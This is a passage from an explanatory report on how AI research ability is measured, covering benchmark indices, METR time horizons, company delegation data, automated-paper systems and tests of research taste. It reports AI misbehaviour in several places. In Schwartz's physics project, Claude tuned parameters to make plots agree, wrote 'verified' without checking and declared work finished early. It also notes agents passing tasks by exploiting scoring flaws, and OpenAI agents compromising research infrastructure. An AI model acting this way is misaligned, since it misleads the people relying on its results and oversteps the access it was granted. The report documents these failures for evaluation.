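| Search and summarise the literature | 3 | Finding a relevant paper, but not summarising a field (TheoPhysEval) |
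| Do routine algebra and integrals | 2 | Yes (all three) |
| Build the physical model | 4 | Only after somebody has chosen the assumptions |
| Interpret results and look for errors | 7 | A little, since an agent has to check its own answer |
| Referee other people's papers | 2 | Not by design, but Astra did find errors in experts' solutions |
| Make figures, draft papers, plan simulations, guide students | 16 | No |

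The tests give good evidence about roughly 11 of the 40 hours and some evidence about another 13. This doesn't mean AI fails at the rest. Language models can draft papers and make figures, but evidence about that work has to come from other sources.

Newer physics tests cover more of the middle rows. *PHYRD* (2026) sets tasks based on reproducing and extending published research. In one part of it, GPT-5.6 Sol earned 140 of 153 points, including 30 of 31 in astrophysics. Tests such as *FrontierPhysics* (2026) have an agent carry out a physics project from start to finish.

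### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

If individual tests saturate and cover so little, combining many of them seems sensible. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts scores from more than 40 benchmarks on a single scale, using a method psychologists developed to compare students who took different exams.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The slope is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. The expected score is

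score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. Epoch uses a statistical program to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the published scores, rather than deciding in advance which tests are hard. Two benchmarks can be compared even if no model has taken both, as long as other models and tests connect them. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

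Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index in November 2026, a record at the time. Two tests in the index, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. The formula predicts that a model at 174 would score 99.8 per cent on ARC-AGI and 91 per cent on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore can't distinguish Fable 5.2 from a better model, though a better model could still score a little higher on WeirdML.

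The formula also assumes that a good enough model would approach 100 per cent on every test. If a tenth of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score only 90 per cent, and the program may treat the errors as extra difficulty.

### What a common factor shows

A single scale makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and they do. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 would mean that two tests rank the models in the same order. The median is 0.79 within a category such as mathematics or coding, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, between categories. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one dimension explains most of the variation, and a smaller one, "Claudiness", captures a pattern typical of Anthropic's models.

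This is good evidence that progress in AI has been broad. If companies had only prepared their models for particular exams, a high score in coding would be a much weaker predictor of a model's score in another subject.

Some of the correlation between benchmark scores comes from differences in the models' release dates. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, shoe size and reading ability correlate among schoolchildren because both increase with age. The number of underlying abilities a study finds also depends on the models and tests in its sample. The *ADELE technical blog* compares three studies that found one, two and three abilities, and attributes the disagreement partly to sets of benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task.

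A common factor can't be used to judge how well models do a task that none of the tests contains. The program uses each benchmark's scores to work out how closely that benchmark follows the general scale, and an untested task has no scores. Correlations also describe the order of the models, not how good they are. Every model could be hopeless at choosing a research topic without changing the correlations among tests of mathematics and coding.

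Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own employees' work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on its index, which covers dozens of tests.

### Do high scores imply broad competence?

The argument that high scores predict ability on untested research tasks starts from the common factor in AI abilities, which have improved together across subjects that have little in common. It would be odd if the improvement stopped exactly where the tests stop. TheoPhysEval strengthens this argument because Astra solved problems in eleven areas of physics, probably without having seen the answers, which were unpublished. Chandra and colleagues can't rule out a leak, though, because some of the experts had used AI tools on their problems. Writing a good proposal or interpreting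 an odd result uses much of the same knowledge and reasoning, so an AI that has them should be able to do those tasks too.

The tests cover different subjects, but almost all of them set tasks whose results someone can check, which suits them to reinforcement learning. Companies can therefore train a model on millions of checkable problems in mathematics and code, and its scores will rise on new checkable problems in physics as well. Nobody has a score as reliable and easy to obtain for whether a research question was worth asking. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* criticizes benchmarks of AI research for being "limited to narrow, verifiable tasks". In open-ended work, researchers often can't tell for some time whether they are succeeding, and may have to go back and try something unconventional.

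Both sides can accept each other's evidence. TheoPhysEval shows that ability transfers from one subject to another. The reply is about transfer from one kind of task to another, which an AI could lack even if its ability transfers between subjects.

So far the evidence on the second kind of transfer is thin, but it supports the reply. Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to the kind of agents that had succeeded on open problems in mathematics. The agents made much less progress and fully solved none. Sous adds that during long projects models still drift, forget earlier results and struggle to find the next useful step. However, human physicists hadn't solved those problems either, and Sous's remarks are an expert's impressions. Hong's result shows that high scores don't guarantee good work, but the work may still improve as scores rise.

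A better test would compare models released at about the same time but with different ECI scores, so that age couldn't produce the correlation. The models and some human scientists would do a range of open-ended research tasks, such as proposing a study or explaining an unexpected measurement. Experts would grade the results without knowing which model or scientist had produced them. If the models with higher ECI scores did clearly better, benchmark scores would be a useful guide to work that benchmarks leave out. If the grades hardly varied with ECI score, the reply would be right. Comparing the models' grades with the scientists' would show whether even the best models were good enough.

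*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a test in which an agent takes on the central question of an unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade the result. This tests the right kind of work, but two papers are too few to show how grades vary with benchmark scores.

AI companies could also test this more directly by giving one of two copies of the same model extra training on checkable problems, then asking experts to compare the two on open-ended work. If the trained copy did better, that would be strong evidence that the ability carries over, because the copies would differ only in that training.

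## Test long tasks and whole research projects

A calculation that takes an expert a day is long for a benchmark question, but scientists' projects last months. An AI that can do every part of a project may still fail to finish it, because an early mistake can spoil later steps or the work can stray from the plan. Evidence about longer work comes from tasks with known human completion times, company records of the jobs researchers give to agents, and attempts to produce whole papers.

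### How METR measures a time horizon

METR expresses an AI system's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the system completes half the time. "Length" here means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, that is √(1 × 4), or two hours, so a single slow worker matters less than in an ordinary average.
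2. An agent attempts each task six times. METR then looks for runs in which the agent passed by cheating, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The curve uses the logarithm of the length, so every doubling counts as an equal step.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

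The curve has the same S shape as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^slope)

When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the ratio is 1 and the chance is one half. The slope describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An invented agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 1 would do this well:

| Task length | Chance of success |
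|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon. Setting the chance to 0.8 and solving for the length gives

80 per cent horizon = 50 per cent horizon × (1/4)^(1/slope)

With a slope of 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, and a flatter curve widens the gap. Huxiu gives GPT-6 Astra a horizon of 12 hours at 50 per cent and 70 minutes at 80 per cent. These differ by a factor of about ten, which implies a slope of about 0.6. On that curve, Astra would succeed at least 95 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about five minutes.

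That last number is an extrapolation, and METR doesn't publish horizons at very high success rates. Measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. But a scientist who wants to use results without checking them needs to know the horizons at such high success rates.

Using the logarithm of task length also means assuming that every tenfold increase in length adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without this assumption. Two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

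A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as how long an agent can work without stopping. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a two-hour task in far less than two hours. The 50 per cent success rate is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A scientist can therefore rely on the AI far more than the average suggests if they can tell in advance which jobs suit it. Otherwise, they have to check everything.

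### The figures for November 2026

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats a press report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days.

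METR needed the new tasks because the best models could already do nearly all the old ones. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was then about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, didn't treat the 12-hour estimate as exact but concluded that the forecast had been much too low. METR later warned that any measurement above 16 hours on the old tasks was unreliable.

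It is also harder to time people on longer tasks. Timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of paid work. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the new set are therefore estimates.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. METR also ignores failed human attempts, so a task that half the people failed can look as easy as one that everybody finished. Counting those failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

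So the speed of improvement is better established than the level. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger professionals, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

METR's task times also differ from a working scientist's, because the people it timed had never seen the tasks before. A two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. An astrophysicist who has maintained the same simulation code for ten years might need twenty minutes for a change that takes a newcomer all afternoon. An AI that can make the change is still useful to her, but it saves her only twenty minutes.

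### Why messy tasks are hard to include

METR's main tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can score. Much research is messier. To include a task like "find out why these two simulations give different results", a tester would have to supply months of background without giving away the answer, time several people who may reach different but defensible conclusions, and pay experts to grade each result. The experts may disagree too. Changing the task to avoid these difficulties may make it less like real research.

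In its original study, METR found that agents succeeded less often on messier tasks. In later work, it found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. A program can pass every test and still be too badly organised for anyone to use.

For the November update, METR added some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's own use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for designing tests, while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". METR's Matt Putz said such tasks are "much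 harder to study, and especially to quantify". There are still too few of them to show a trend that can be compared with the 3.6 months.

### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

A company's own records cover real work, mess included. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report subtitled *The jagged frontier*, estimated how often agents completed the tasks that its researchers gave them without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) includes the figures for longer tasks:

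| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the coding tasks as complex. With rates this different, the average of 46 per cent is a poor guide to any particular job. Agents might succeed much more often for a research group that mostly monitors simulations than for one that mostly writes fast numerical code.

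Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and their choices changed during the year. The rise from 23 to 46 per cent may partly reflect better models and partly reflect people learning which jobs to delegate. The rise could also understate the models' improvement, because researchers who trust an agent more will give it harder work.

Scoring is another weakness. According to OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (September 2026), an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have taken. OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes, which may well include the messiest tasks, where a plausible result turns out months later to be useless.

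According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, so a count of unaided successes would have missed most of the useful work the agents did. But an expert had to notice that something was going wrong and know what to tell the agent. High-level planning was also still a minimal fraction of what agents produced.

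Anthropic uses a looser standard. The Rundown AI reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The figure gives more weight to tasks that take people longer, and it depends partly on Claude's own ratings. Anthropic's figure is closer than OpenAI's to the Princeton professor's claim, because the claim and Anthropic's figure both include work in which an expert may steer the AI.

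In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses company data to argue that METR's horizons badly mislead people about real work. Naam estimates that the horizon at an 80 per cent success rate is about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks and nine minutes for Google's. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

Some gap surely exists, and OpenAI says that its models do less well on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, but the size of the gap is less certain. Naam's comparison uses estimates derived from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not METR's direct measurements of them. Critics also point out that some tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of the tasks that researchers delegate can't succeed, perhaps because the data are missing or the idea is wrong, even a perfect agent can succeed on at most 80 per cent,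 and a slightly imperfect one would fall short of that at any task length. METR's tasks are designed to be solvable, so they don't have this limit.

All these records come from AI companies. No model met the standard for an employee in Hong's trial at Epoch AI, which suggests that the difficulty isn't unique to OpenAI. But nobody has published a comparable record for an astrophysics department.

### Papers written without a scientist

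The best-known attempt to automate a whole study is The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI. It proposes an idea in machine learning, writes and runs the code, and turns the results into a paper. In 2025 Sakana submitted three papers written by the system's second version to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the experiment. Reviewers knew that three of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones.

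One paper, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance. Sakana then withdrew it, as planned. The other two papers scored too low to be accepted.

This was an achievement for 2025, but a modest one. The workshop accepted roughly 60 to 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 20 to 30 per cent at the main conference, so two out of three ordinary submissions would probably have got in. Sakana's staff had picked the three papers from a larger batch and judged none of them good enough for the main conference.

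Schwartz's main complaint about such systems is that developers run hundreds or thousands of trials and call the best one interesting, which makes the successes seem "a bit forced" to him. A system that writes one good paper in a hundred can produce three good ones by writing 300, but somebody has to find them. When we estimate how much of a scientist's work AI can do, that search counts as human work.

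Beel, Kan and Baumgart tried the first version themselves in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025). Five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. One experiment meant to save energy improved accuracy instead and used more computing power. The system also classed well-known techniques as new, and some manuscripts contained placeholder text or invented numbers. Each paper cost only $6 to $15 and took about three and a half hours of a person's time.

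Some faults are invisible in a finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four of them in two automated systems, including the second version of The AI Scientist: choosing benchmarks that are too easy, letting test data leak into training, using a misleading measure of success, and trying many variants but reporting only the one that scored best. They found several and recommended that journals ask for the code and the full log of the work.

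These papers had no fixed answer key, which makes systems hard to compare. AstaBench, a set of more than 2,400 research problems that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, includes more uniform end-to-end tests. The agent must carry out a research task in computer science and submit a report, the code and the results. A language model then checks all three against a list of required steps, so describing an experiment in the report isn't enough if the code never ran it.

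The best agent in the original tests earned about 70 per cent of the marks for individual steps, but completed every step in only about 1 per cent of the studies. Both figures come from systems more than a year old and are surely too low for today's. The gap between them still matters, because an expert might find a study that is 70 per cent complete useful, but a fully automated laboratory using such an agent would almost never complete one.

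### A physicist and 110 drafts

Schwartz's project with Claude Opus 4.5 falls between these attempts and ordinary research. Collisions between electrons and positrons produce a spray of particles, whose shape physicists describe with a number called the C-parameter. The usual approximations break down at the Sudakov shoulder, a point in the C-parameter's distribution. Schwartz wanted a calculation that would correct the prediction there. He was confident he could do it himself, so he could judge Claude's work.

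First he asked the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and all of them failed badly. He then limited himself to giving Claude written instructions. He could not edit files or paste in his own calculations, but he could pass on work by GPT or Gemini. The three models drew up a plan, which Claude divided into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude saved a summary of each task in a separate file so that it could look up earlier results.

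After three days Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft. The draft looked professional and its plots matched expectations. Then Schwartz read it closely and found problems at every level:

- Claude had adjusted parameters to make its plots agree, instead of looking for the mistake that made them disagree.
- In a plot with an uncertainty band, it had left out one source of uncertainty because the effect seemed too large, then smoothed the curve.
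- The formula on which the whole paper depended was wrong. Claude had carried it over from a different physical system without adapting it.
- Asked to verify its formulas, it produced documents with coefficients that weren't in the paper.
- It had asserted that one quantity grew in proportion to another, when a proper derivation gave the square.
- It had declared a stage of 14 tasks finished after seven.

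Claude fixed the wrong formula only after Schwartz had spent hours working out where the problem was. He told Claude which part was wrong and asked for a new derivation, and Claude then corrected the formula and the calculations that followed from it. Claude also didn't know which standard checks to run. Once Schwartz named them, it did each in about five minutes, compared with the two weeks he thought a student might have taken.

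He had GPT and Gemini check the calculations too. They caught many of Claude's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral. In a few cases, though, all three models missed the same terms, so their agreement didn't prove that a calculation was correct.

The final paper took two weeks, over 110 drafts and 36 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). It contains a new theorem of a kind that is rare in the field, and other physicists are using it. Schwartz estimates that he would have needed three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. That makes the project six to eleven times faster than working alone, so his figure of "tenfold" is near the top of the range. He may have misjudged the comparison, as METR's programmers did, but he could hardly have finished alone in two weeks.

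Claude did nearly all of this project under supervision, performing every calculation and making every figure, but the version it would have handed in unaided was wrong. The same two weeks could therefore support a claim that Claude did more than 90 per cent of the work or none of it, depending on whether supervised work counts.

### Six ways that autonomous research fails

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had six AI agents attempt four machine-learning papers, with each agent handling one stage of the work. Three attempts failed while the agents were building or evaluating the method. The fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI as first author. Four attempts are too few for a reliable failure rate, but Trehan and Chopra recorded what went wrong and found six recurring failures.

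Agents fell back on defaults from their training data, even when the instructions called for something else. When a planned method proved hard to implement, they replaced it with an easier one. They lost track of earlier decisions and results over long tasks, and they announced success despite obvious failure. They also lacked specialist knowledge and designed weak experiments.

Schwartz independently encountered most of these failures in a different field and with a different way of working. Claude kept returning to textbook conventions after he told it to use different ones, simplified a formula it couldn't implement, and wrote "verified" when it had checked nothing. The overlap makes it less likely that the failures came from one badly built system, but both sets of observations concern models from 2025.

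| Failure | Evidence from the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Falling back on defaults | GPT-5.6 Sol applied a familiar rule about the centre of mass where it didn't hold |
| Drifting from the plan | Sous still sees this in long physics projects |
| Losing earlier results | Sous sees this too, though notes and files help |
| Announcing success too early | OpenAI withdrew three mathematics papers over a sign error the day after releasing them |
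| Lacking specialist knowledge | Much reduced in physics, where GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 specialist calculations |
| Designing weak experiments | METR's staff found none of the models' test designs useful |

Specialist knowledge has clearly improved the most, and the evidence that a problem persists is strongest for weak design. The evidence on defaults is a single slip on a short problem. As for announcing success too early, three papers were withdrawn from a release of more than 700. That is a small number, but it might be higher in a field without proof checkers. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts the same day, according to The Rundown AI.

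Agents can also take actions that nobody asked for, a problem that isn't on Trehan and Chopra's list. In July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. An agent that works unaided needs permission to run code and change files, so somebody must also watch for such actions. A test of finished papers wouldn't measure this extra supervision.

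### The arithmetic of reliability

If an AI gets each of a project's n steps right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole project right with probability pⁿ. For a project of 20 steps, that is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, if it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent, if it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. The difference of four percentage points per step might barely show up on a benchmark, but it more than doubles the project's chance of success.

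An expert can make the same difference by checking. At 95 per cent reliability, five steps in every hundred contain an error. If she catches and repairs four of those five, only one step in a hundred is still wrong, and

0.05 × (1 − 4/5) = 0.01, so the project succeeds 0.99²⁰ = 82 per cent of the time

The project has gone from probably wrong to probably right without any improvement in the AI. If she catches only half the errors, 2.5 per cent of steps remain wrong and the project succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The table also includes a project of 102 steps, the number of tasks in Schwartz's plan.

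| Steps that are right after any repairs | 20-step project succeeds | 102-step project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.5% |
| 97.5% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 82% | 36% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

For a project as long as Schwartz's, an expert who catches four errors in five raises the chance of success only to 36 per cent. As projects get longer, the expert has to catch a larger share of the errors, or the AI has to make them less often.

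The effort a scientist spends checking an AI's work depends more on the number of steps than on the number of errors. If the AI gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, a 20-step project contains one error on average, but she has to check all 20 steps because she doesn't know where the error is.

The same arithmetic helps to explain why time horizons can grow so fast. At 95 per cent per step, the chance of finishing falls to one half after about 13 steps, and at 99 per cent after about 69, so cutting errors to a fifth makes the horizon about five times longer. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed a model of this kind in which each minute of a task carries the same risk of failure. In such a model, the 80 per cent horizon is about a third of the 50 per cent one. In Huxiu's figures for GPT-6 Astra it is a tenth, so constant risk can't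 be the whole explanation. Some tasks are much harder than others of the same length, as is also suggested by GPT-5's certain success on some tasks and certain failure on others.

The weakest assumption is that steps succeed or fail independently. On AstaBench, ten steps at 70 per cent each would all succeed 3 per cent of the time if they were independent, which isn't far from the observed 1 per cent. But in Schwartz's project, a single wrong formula damaged everything after it. When errors cluster like this, more projects can come out entirely right because the errors fall in fewer of them, but each failed project is harder to rescue. Agents also repair some of their own mistakes, for instance when a program crashes, but a wrong physical assumption doesn't cause a crash that would alert them to it.

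Errors that the AI and its checker share are worse still. If one model misses a fifth of another's errors and a third model independently misses a fifth of those, only 4 per cent get through. If both checkers miss the same errors, the third model adds nothing and a fifth still get through. The terms that Claude, GPT and Gemini all missed were errors of this kind. Schwartz found them because he knew the physics well enough to do the calculation himself.

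## Test the choice of questions and experiments

In almost every test so far, people chose the AI's task. Schwartz picked the Sudakov shoulder, specialists wrote TheoPhysEval's fifty problems, and OpenAI's researchers decided which tasks to delegate. These tests don't measure the ability to generate ideas, which the scientists in Anthropic's survey ranked as most important. Generating ideas is also what people most often say AI can't do.

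Many researchers call this skill taste. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) divides it into strategic taste, "picking what mountain to climb on", and tactical taste, choosing how to climb it. A biologist uses strategic taste to decide whether to study ageing or cancer, and tactical taste to decide which cells to treat next. An AI could be good at one and poor at the other. According to Axios' *AI's taste test* (2026), some AI optimists and some critics think nobody can teach a machine taste of any kind. We can test current systems for it, though that prediction also covers all future ones.

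### Why judgement is hard to test

An expert can look up or work out the answer to a calculation, but it may take years to find out whether a research question was a good choice. As a shortcut, Mahajan and colleagues ranked 200 papers from early 2024 by how fast they were being cited, as a measure of how much each had helped its field. This needs no expert judges, but it favours techniques that others can reuse at once, and a theory that people appreciate only ten years later would score badly.

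A group that spends two years on one question doesn't find out what it would have learned from another, so if an AI recommended the other question, nobody can tell whether the AI was right. Logs of whether scientists or AI supplied the ideas don't solve this problem, because scientists who never ask an AI for ideas can't find out how good its ideas are.

Asking experts is quicker, but they disagree. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals. At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. When experts disagree this much, no AI could score well on a test of how often it matches their opinions.

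### Choosing experiments when results come quickly

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) avoided the long wait by using problems where an experiment takes hours and a program can score the result in minutes. They wrote eight open-ended tasks based on AI research. The tasks are secret, but they published an unused one as an illustration. The researcher gets about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must select the 500 million that will train the best small language model. Much of the text is spam or cookie notices, and there is over a hundred times more Chinese than Zulu. The researcher must decide what to filter out, how often to repeat text in the scarce languages and what to try first.

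The AI under test describes an experiment in words and leaves all the coding to a separate agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which carries out the experiment and reports the result. The AI under test then decides what to do next. Twenty-four human experts worked the same way, with the same agent. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and they spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the topic beforehand. They weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

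Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, an Nvidia chip for training AI models. At least two experts tried each task, and only the best human attempt counted. The measure of taste is

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed ÷ chip hours the AI needed

to reach the same score. That score is the final result of whichever did worse, who counts as having used all 40 hours. If an AI takes 20 hours to reach the score on which the expert finished, its multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2.

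| Model | Compute multiplier | Chip hours it needs for each hour the expert needs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.03 | 33 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model is probably more efficient than the best human attempts, but perhaps only slightly. The interval is wide because a model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by factors of ten or more, which also makes 2.3 a poor guide to any particular problem. The trend is clearer, with the multiplier of the best models doubling about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an attempt by an expert.

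The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only final scores, the models' results relative to the experts' doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. AI has quickly become more efficient at reaching the level of a good expert, but it is progressing more slowly beyond that level.

The test also gives some evidence about originality. A language model classified 540 of the AI's final submissions and found no component that was new to the published literature. About 1,600 other experiments from the best runs contained none either. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so this result doesn't prove that AI can't. Of the experts' submissions, 72 per cent combined known methods, 20 per cent tuned a standard recipe and 8 per cent altered a known method. Forty hours of computing on a problem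 set by someone else may be too little for invention.

The experts were better than Fable 5.1 at deciding whether an improvement was real. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Mistaking chance for progress wastes a few chip hours in this test, but it would waste much more time in a field where each result takes a month.

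Most scientists also don't have a program that tells them how well they are doing. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn gave the AI neither its scores nor the data to compute them. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison was unfair to the AI because the experts had kept their scores. Even so, the 2.3 is best read as applying to research with fast, reliable feedback. It covers only tactical taste, because the problems were already set.

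### Judging proposals before anyone has tried them

TASTE comes closer to testing strategic taste. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, many of them answering questions taken from real projects. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

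Discussion raised the researchers' agreement to 68 per cent on judgements they were strongly confident in. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart, for which estimated agreement was 77 per cent. The test therefore contains the clearest cases, which should make it easier for an AI with good judgement.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both did very well on general tests of agents. Almost all the models Baig and colleagues tested scored within two standard deviations of chance, so luck could explain their results.

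With 92 pairs, even a score of 60 per cent is weak evidence of any ability, because random guessing would score at least that high about 4 per cent of the time. If twenty models guessed independently, there would be a better than even chance that at least one reached 60 per cent.

The test may also underestimate the models. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had used very few tokens and had no web search. More reasoning might help, since Opus 5.0's multiplier on TasteVal rose as it reasoned more. Fable 5 also reached 69 per cent on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it, although a proposal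 that answers the question perfectly can still be a poor use of a year.

### How AI can beat experts on one test and fail the other

TasteVal scores a choice by its measured outcome, while TASTE scores it by agreement with experts. A strange experiment therefore earns full credit on TasteVal if it works, but a proposal for the same experiment earns nothing on TASTE if the researchers disliked it, even if it would have worked.

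TasteVal also gives the AI feedback, so the AI can start with a poor guess, see the result and try something better. On TASTE, it has to judge an untried idea once and never learns whether it was right. A system with mediocre intuition that learns quickly from results would do well on TasteVal and badly on TASTE. Many scientists work in conditions between the two, where they get some feedback but it is slow and expensive.

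Experts' opinions of untried ideas can also be wrong. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) summarises a large 2024 study in which reviewers judged ideas from LLMs to be more novel than experts' ideas but slightly less feasible. When researchers carried out the ideas in a 2025 study, the AI's advantage disappeared. The models are now old, so these results don't show whose ideas are better today. But they show that a proposal can impress experts and then disappoint them, and in these studies the experts' first opinions favoured the AI.

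A low score on TASTE could mean that the models have poor judgement, that the researchers do, or both. Carrying out the proposals in all 92 pairs would help show which. The models' low scores would reflect a real weakness if the researchers' favourites usually produced better results, but not if the favourites did no better than the rejected proposals.

Comparisons made during real research would be even more useful. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* attributes one to Anthropic, in which Claude Opus 4.7's proposed next step was judged better than the human researcher's in 50 per cent of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60 per cent. If the figures are right, Opus 4.7 matched the researchers and Mythos did better than them. But the figures are second-hand, and they cover only the next step in a project that a person had already started.

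### When AI picks the question

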